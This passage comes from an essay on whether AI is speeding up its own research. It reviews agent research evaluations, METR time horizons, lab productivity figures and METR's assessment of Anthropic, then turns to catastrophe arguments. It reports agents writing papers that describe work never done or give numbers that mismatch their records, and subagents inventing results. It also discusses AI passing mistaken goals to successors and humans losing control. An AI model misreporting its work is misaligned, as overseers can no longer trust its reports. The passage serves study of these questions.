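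The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them as soon as a test failed, and moved on to something less ambitious. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other run, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no such detector could exist, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

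Kirgis and colleagues made only five runs: two pilots, the two graded runs, and a repeat of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. The graders were coauthors of the study who had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. The study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These limitations probably don't explain scores as low as 1 and 2, particularly since the AI reviewers criticized many of the same faults.

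The scores' implications for an intelligence explosion are less clear. A good human researcher given six days might well fail to write a NeurIPS paper too, though an agent reads and writes far faster. The test shows that Opus 4.8 couldn't take over a whole project of this kind, but it might still make human researchers much faster. Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

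A larger test with some newer models gave a similar result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up papers from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, along with the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent never did or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

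Most of these problems come from physics, chemistry and materials science, and only three are about machine learning. The grading was strict, since a paper failed if it failed a single item. The grader was GPT-6 Astra, an AI system that graded its own papers as well as those of the other systems. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misreporting in their agents' finished papers. Their setup may have helped, because the agent in charge had instructions to double-check results. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented a result five times, and the agent in charge caught it each time. Dishonest reporting may therefore be easier to fix than poor judgment about which experiment to run.

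### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence on the other side is METR's series of time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form,

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage and not how long it works, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

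METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

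Individual horizon estimates are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set METR used before January 2026 had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

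A more serious problem is that the tasks leave out features of real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can evaluate. Drawing on METR's own list of further differences, Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, rarely require using a scarce resource sparingly, and seldom punish mistakes. A research project involves other agents, scarce resources and penalties for mistakes, and the AI agents in the shadow evaluations had particular trouble managing their resources.

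The human times also come from people new to the task, and an expert who already knows the code may need only a tenth as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. In that data, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustments). The chart-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer. A tenfold allowance for experts' familiarity with the code would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

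Witkin goes too far in concluding that the METR chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. If agents' horizons on messy work were 40 times shorter but doubled just as often, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 19 months. So the growth rate on open-ended work matters more than the present gap. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels. But Naam finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend would imply. A few months of data from one company can't settle the growth rate, but these data do cover open-ended work.

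METR's newer tests include tasks that call for judgment, and models did badly on some of them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first failure is more relevant here, because AI researchers who can't design a good evaluation can't tell whether their new model is an improvement.

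### The trial with experienced developers

Time horizons don't measure whether AI makes people more productive. METR tested that in 2025 with a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI allowed, a figure that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still believed it had.

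Skeptics cited the result widely, but it describes tools from early 2025. METR then began a longer replication, and new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that AI was now speeding developers up. The size of the speedup was hard to estimate because many programmers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI. If those who gain the most avoid such a trial, it will understate the benefit.

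Some of the trial's lessons have held up better than its 19% figure. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, because code can pass every test and still need a lot of fixing before anyone would use it. If programmers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up at all, staff surveys at AI companies are weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

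### Adding more agents

One agent may be a mediocre researcher, but a company can run many at once, and growth models of an intelligence explosion assume large benefits from this. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to an exponent λ of 1 in the growth equation. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4.

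Naam argues that experiments with groups of agents show nothing like this. Extra agents solve many problems faster but do little to make harder problems solvable. The table shows how much the exponent matters if output grows as a power of the number of agents.

| Exponent | Agents needed to double output | Output of 10,000 agents compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10,000 times |
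| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times as many | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | 2.5 times |

Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, so going from 10,000 agents to 20,000 would raise output by 7.5%, and going from one billion to two billion would raise it by only 3.3%. The effective λ shrinks toward zero as the workforce grows. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a loop that depended on adding agents would eventually slow down.

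Extra speed or extra copies can't always make up for limited ability, because more attempts help little when each one is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem. A hundred agents then have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and a thousand are almost certain to succeed. But if each agent's chance is one in a million, even 10,000 agents have only about a 1% chance. Copies of the same model also tend to share blind spots, so their attempts aren't really independent. Someone also has to recognize the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is easy for a proof but hard for a research plan.

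Naam acknowledges that the evidence for his argument is thin. The curves he relies on often plot test scores, which have the same problem of scale as chess ratings. Test scores also have a maximum, so they must eventually flatten even if ability keeps improving.

The curves may also describe agents that nobody had trained to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, said that earlier attempts at cooperation had not worked very well. Splitting up a job also helps because each agent can process only a limited amount of text at once. The article also warns that groups of agents may be prone to groupthink, which adding more agents wouldn't fix.

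### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most impressive result from a group of agents so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for one agent working nonstop.

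This result shows that large groups of agents can be useful for hard problems, but it didn't come from a controlled experiment. As Naam points out, the number of agents OpenAI ran doesn't measure how much each one added. A fair comparison would give the same problem to 100 agents for a year, which is the same amount of work. If the 100 agents also found the proof, the larger group added only speed, but if they got stuck, it added ability as well.

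The origin of the central idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did the enormous work of carrying out a plan that people had conceived, which would fit Naam's view that agents are better at searching than at conceptual breakthroughs.

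Even on Naam's reading, the result should worry skeptics somewhat. An intelligence explosion is largely a matter of speed, and doing a year's work in 88 hours is a hundredfold speedup. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case because it needs no experiments, while ten thousand agents working on AI would have to share the same chips for their tests.

### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

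Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, he argues that much of this research consists of collecting easy gains through persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring fields, which current models do extremely well. He adds that wherever companies can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He says AI research "has those same verifiable properties". Once models match the best researchers, he expects each copy to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works about ten times as fast and around the clock.

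Checking works so well in mathematics because it takes little effort and is nearly infallible. When Anthropic's Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so no mathematician has to read it to know that it is correct. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

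Some AI research is like this. Anyone can measure whether a program runs faster with the same output, or whether a small model reaches a given accuracy in less training time. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks where agents have already beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of models about as capable as GPT-2 and using weaker models to train stronger ones. These gains are real, and a company could make many of them quickly.

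Patel's description fits training methods and designs for the largest models less well, because a fair test takes so much compute and results from small models may not carry over to large ones. If a test takes three months, the agent gets four rounds of practice a year on each set of chips, which is very different from the training that produced AI mathematicians.

The parts of research that are hardest to check are the ones the agents in the shadow evaluations got wrong: choosing among hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed. Designing evaluations is also hard to check, because there is no simple way to test whether an evaluation is good. Being easy to check doesn't guarantee that agents can do a task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents at the company complete without help 79% of tasks that involve monitoring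 training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code for running finished models, even though programmers can test such code.

Patel makes the good counterpoint that mathematicians need judgment too. Nobody can verify a half-finished proof strategy, yet models trained on whether the final proof worked seem to have learned which strategies are promising. Similarly, an AI doing research might acquire taste from seeing which projects led to better models. I find it hard to see what would rule this out in principle, but the resources each lesson requires are an obstacle.

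A reliable AI judge of research would also get around the problem, because companies could train agents on open-ended projects without waiting for the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint of one in the AI reviews that kept rejecting their agents' drafts. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Giving the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

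## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies already give agents research work every day, and in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published figures on this work. Some measure how much of the work AI does, and others measure how quickly the models improve. The hypothesis depends on how quickly models improve, since a company could hand most of its work to AI without its models getting better any faster.

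### How much of the work AI does

In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff ran agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays per day of human work. By October, each researcher was running agents for 5.7 such workdays per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

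On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeed without help 86% of the time. They succeed less often on longer tasks, but OpenAI estimates that between March and October, their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The curve METR uses for time horizons allows a rough comparison with outside tests. If we treat these as tasks of three and six hours, the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time rose from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling every five months. But the curve also became flatter, so when we extend it to shorter tasks, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from 13 to 17 minutes over the same period. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete long tasks without becoming much more reliable on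 short ones. This may be why Naam, who looks at 80% success, sees such slow growth. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would affect all these figures.

People still do most of the directing. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. When OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, those working on pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights, Infobae reports. Staff working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.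 A few researchers' recollections are weak evidence, but if Codex keeps contributing more to the ideas, that will matter more than the number of agents running.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. A team that loses 40% of its people should lose at most about 40% of its pace, so staff who would accept that trade value the agents at a speed-up of no more than 1.7 times. By the same reasoning, the compute answer is equivalent to no more than 1.4 times. These speed-ups are modest, though people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues even hypothetically.

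Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with similar weaknesses.

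Individual gains can be much larger than the company's because of bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that if coding originally took half of the time, even instant coding could at most double output.

Anthropic also has an index of how far AI has taken over its research, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else sped up, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come mostly from work that people and AI do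 together.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most thorough outside study of whether all this speeds up progress. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They saw test scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, compute figures for different kinds of training, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

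METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds tests that aren't public. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a simple form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C−D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise as ability overtakes difficulty. This puts models that took different tests on one scale. A straight line on the index already represents exponential progress, and a steeper one means a faster exponential.

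METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the newest models was about 1.7. Based on everything its staff saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

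METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Anthropic's compute was already growing every year before October 2025, so it could explain a change in the rate of progress only if its growth had sped up a lot. For example, suppose an index that rose 14 points a year, Epoch's estimate for leading models, began to rise by 27. If each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points, the extra 13 points would require compute to grow by another factor of seven each year, say from threefold to about twentyfold. METR had the compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed such a jump.

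Attributing the speed-up to AI is harder. METR's best guess is that about 80% of it, as of October 2026, comes from Anthropic's use of its own models in research. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains the reasoning. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also described promising directions they found only because they could have Claude try ten ideas and see which worked.

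The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people involved (Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos #3*). AI may well have become the main cause during 2026, but the bend in the curve doesn't show that it did.

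METR also looked for obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It found no significant ones, but its view changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

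Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and that the information is commercially sensitive. That's a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean readers have to rely mainly on METR's word for the 80% figure, the most important number in the dispute. The redacted evidence isn't conclusive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to put it together.

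Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Crossing it commits the company to stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. In November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

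The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the announcement rests partly on a forecast, it adds little to METR's evidence. Anthropic has incentives in both directions, since investors like fast progress but reaching the threshold brings expensive obligations.

### Less dramatic explanations

Robin Hanson and other skeptics doubt that METR's result means what it seems to. Progress may have made a single jump, the tests may no longer measure progress well, or Anthropic may have made a change to its training that it can't repeat.

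Toby Ord thinks the size of Mythos explains much of the change. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-time gain, and allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. The size of this correction is plausible. In the example above, where an index rises 27 points in a year instead of 14, a speed-up of 1.4 would account for about 20 of those points, and roughly three times as much training compute would produce the other seven. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris is right about METR's reasoning, but outsiders can check only the scores, which are also consistent with Ord's explanation.

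Naam attributes the acceleration to Anthropic catching up. Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's for a long time, and Mythos put them narrowly ahead. If a company starts the year 13 points behind the frontier and catches up while the frontier rises 14 points, it gains 27 points, 1.9 times the frontier's gain. Once it has caught up, it can't keep gaining at that rate unless the frontier speeds up too. METR agrees that the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies. But 13 points is nearly a year of progress at the frontier's pace, so catching up explains the whole doubling only if Anthropic was that far behind. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced, according to Rodriguez.

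Saturated benchmarks could distort the index because item response theory stretches the scale near the top. By the formula above, a model that improves from 98% to 99% on a test gains as much estimated ability as one that improves from 50% to 67%. When models score near the top on most tests, a handful of questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys, can make the index much too high or too low. METR has a good answer to this objection. It repeated the analysis with different benchmarks, different statistical methods and some models left out, and almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast.

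Those checks help less if companies train their models on tasks resembling the benchmarks. Such training raises scores faster than general usefulness, and changing the mix of benchmarks won't reveal this if the training covers all of them. METR lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also suggests that Anthropic may earlier have tuned its models to tests less than its rivals did. If Anthropic then started tuning as much as they do, some of the apparent acceleration would not be real. Hanson's own doubt is that models may be getting much better at mathematics and coding without getting much better at other work, which could be true even if training hasn't inflated the scores.

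METR replies that the index has also sometimes missed real progress. Scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, yet AI has begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This is good evidence that test scores can understate what models do, though it comes only from a field where answers are easy to verify.

Anthropic might also have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning (practice by trial and error). Suppose total training compute triples in a year while the share going to reinforcement learning rises from 10% to 40%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows twelvefold, and scores on checkable tasks could jump even though total compute grew no faster than before. METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself rule this out. METR saw figures for different kinds of training, so it could have noticed such a shift,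 but the public can't tell how large any such shift was. The boost would be temporary anyway, since a 40% share can grow at most 2.5-fold before it reaches 100%.

Naam cites Garicano and Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI itself.

None of these explanations is strong enough to justify dismissing METR's result, though several could be partly true. A real acceleration of between 1.4 and 2 times on checkable tasks seems likely, but how much AI contributed to it is much less certain.

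### OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

If AI assistance were now the main driver of progress, other companies that rely heavily on it should be speeding up too. On OpenAI's version of the capability index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, and the two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods. But most of the growth in OpenAI's use of agents came after May 2026, and better research takes months to reach a finished model.

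OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another measure that shows a sharper change. It tracks the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, which is lower when a model better predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little improvement in pretraining for almost three years after that, up to GPT-5.2, and then a very large improvement during 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

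OpenAI attributes the steep improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. This weakens the argument that faster progress shows AI is causing the speedup, because OpenAI used agents heavily during 2026 and still considers them a minor factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared straight and curved fits to four measures of progress and found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of them. That acceleration also has an ordinary explanation, since it apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

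Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate as of October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

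In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. He may have been using the term broadly, to include any help from AI, and gains since October could be real. But the October report is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight for the period it covers than a general remark in an interview.

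Anthropic shows a doubling on its index, OpenAI a small increase and Google DeepMind none, although all three use AI for much of their coding. Either Anthropic uses AI much more effectively, or something specific to Anthropic, such as catching up, explains part of its acceleration.

### Why one doubling isn't enough

Even if METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason, the loop may not be able to sustain itself. If r is 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually yields only one extra doubling of software efficiency, and the pace then returns to its earlier level. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI's contribution to research has to keep growing.

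METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is. Let f be the fraction of current progress that comes from AI's help with research. If the pace has settled, f works like the reproduction number borrowed from epidemiology, and each unit of progress from other sources grows to a total of

1 / (1 − f)

The loop sustains itself only if f reaches 1. In METR's central estimate, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9. Eighty percent of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so f is 0.72/1.9, or about 0.38.

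| Current pace (2024–25 = 1) | Part due to AI, at 80% of the increase | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 1.6 | 0.53 |

Even a tripled pace would leave the feedback at about half the strength it needs to sustain itself. The central estimate lies between Naam's figure, equivalent to an f of 0.1 to 0.2, and the roughly 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If METR is right, Naam has underestimated the feedback loop, but a loop well short of self-sustaining would also produce a pace of 1.9.

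The calculation assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025 and that the pace has stopped changing, but METR sees signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. A loop heading for an explosion would also pass through 1.9, so a single measurement can't show whether the loop is heading for an explosion or about to level off.

Measurements from several generations of models could show whether a speedup in AI progress fades, levels off or continues to grow. Suppose each generation brings the same gain on the index, and the time needed falls from 12 months for the first generation to 6 for the second. In the table's "fades" column, progress returns to its old pace as ideas get harder to find. In "levels off", each further increase in pace is half as large as the one before. In "keeps accelerating", each generation after the second takes 30% less time than the one before.

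| Generation | Fades | Levels off | Keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

By the third generation, it would be fairly clear whether the speed-up was fading. But the case that levels off and the one that accelerates, at 4.8 and 4.2 months, would still be too close to tell apart with a measurement as uncertain as METR's. The accelerating case isn't moving twice as fast as the other until the fifth generation. Anthropic is arguably at the second row.

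Shrinking times would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if compute, staff and spending grew no faster than before, since a company can also speed up by buying more compute and hiring more people. Each model would also have to have done much of the research behind the next one. The three unreleased models in METR's data finished training within about four months, which is too little time for each to have contributed much to its successor. The times should also exclude deliberate pauses, such as the two weeks in 2026 when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models to improve security. Finally, the gains would have to show up on new tests that the companies hadn't trained for, including some of the open-ended research that agents still do badly.

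## Whether the danger is overstated

Someone can expect AI to improve very quickly and still doubt that a catastrophe would follow. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. In the letter declining Alexander's debate, Pinker called most such scenarios preposterous.

Some objections are only about timing. If businesses take decades to reorganize around AI, or machines take years to build, the same disaster could still happen later. Other objections are about the size of the danger, which would be smaller whenever it came if AI had no motive to seize power, gained little power from being clever, or faced rivals of equal ability.

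### The case for worrying

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would increase the risks of AI in three ways, the first of which is that people would have less time to react. Using estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, while laws and treaties would take as long to make as they do now. Defenders might keep up in cybersecurity, where both sides work with software, but they might not in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

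Second, people could lose control of the systems. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI with the wrong goals could also pass them on to the successor it helps train. If each generation had a 99% chance of keeping the goals its developers intended, the chance of those goals surviving 50 generations would be only about 60%.

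Third, whoever controlled the AI might escape the usual checks on power. Courts, rival companies and foreign armies can't restrain someone who can vastly outthink and outmaneuver them. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Automating government work would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs.

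Chan and colleagues concede a good deal to their critics. AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI could also speed up safety research, and its spread to many users could preserve the balance of power. They conclude that governments should prepare, starting by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does. That would be worth doing even if the chance of an explosion were fairly low.

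### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known argument for a gradual transition in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society the way earlier technologies did, slowly and through people's choices. They still consider it important, and compare it to the industrial revolution. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gives the text of a keynote that Narayanan delivered in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The keynote describes four stages.

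1. Methods: models gain new abilities.
2. Products: developers turn those abilities into usable tools, such as coding agents.
3. Early adoption: users learn by trial and error how to work with the tools.
4. Adaptation: organizations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology.

Narayanan expects the fourth stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun even in software engineering. His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through gears and belts, and owners at first replaced the engine with an electric generator, which didn't work. The benefits came once they used electricity to send power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labor laws.

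The economic data so far fit this account. Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion in July 2026 that AI hadn't significantly disrupted employment and that people were staying in their jobs longer. He found productivity growth fairly robust but "nothing really amazing". Hanson adds on Overcoming Bias that AI companies' revenue has leveled off far below what would justify their spending, which raises fears of a crash. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue, which had risen fivefold in five months by May 2026, so any plateau must be recent or come from other companies.

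But productivity figures are a poor measure of how capable AI is. Suppose AI could double the output of every worker whose employer reorganized around it. If employers took 40 years to reorganize, AI would add about 1.7% a year to productivity growth, and the economy would look good but unremarkable. If they took ten years, it would add about 7% a year. One of Hanson's readers gives an example of how such delays arise inside a company. An AI could make a piece of shared code three times faster, but colleagues might still reject the change because they hadn't had time to understand and trust it.

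Narayanan also says the framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he argues that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. So the framework mainly describes what to expect without an intelligence explosion, though the claim about jobs would still apply if one happened.

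Some of the dangers don't depend on adoption. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out, and could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. They could lose control of such a system before it had any customers. A criminal could use a powerful hacking tool right away, while hospitals may have to reorganize to defend themselves. Slow adoption would therefore delay job losses but leave many defenses out of date.

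### Slow construction

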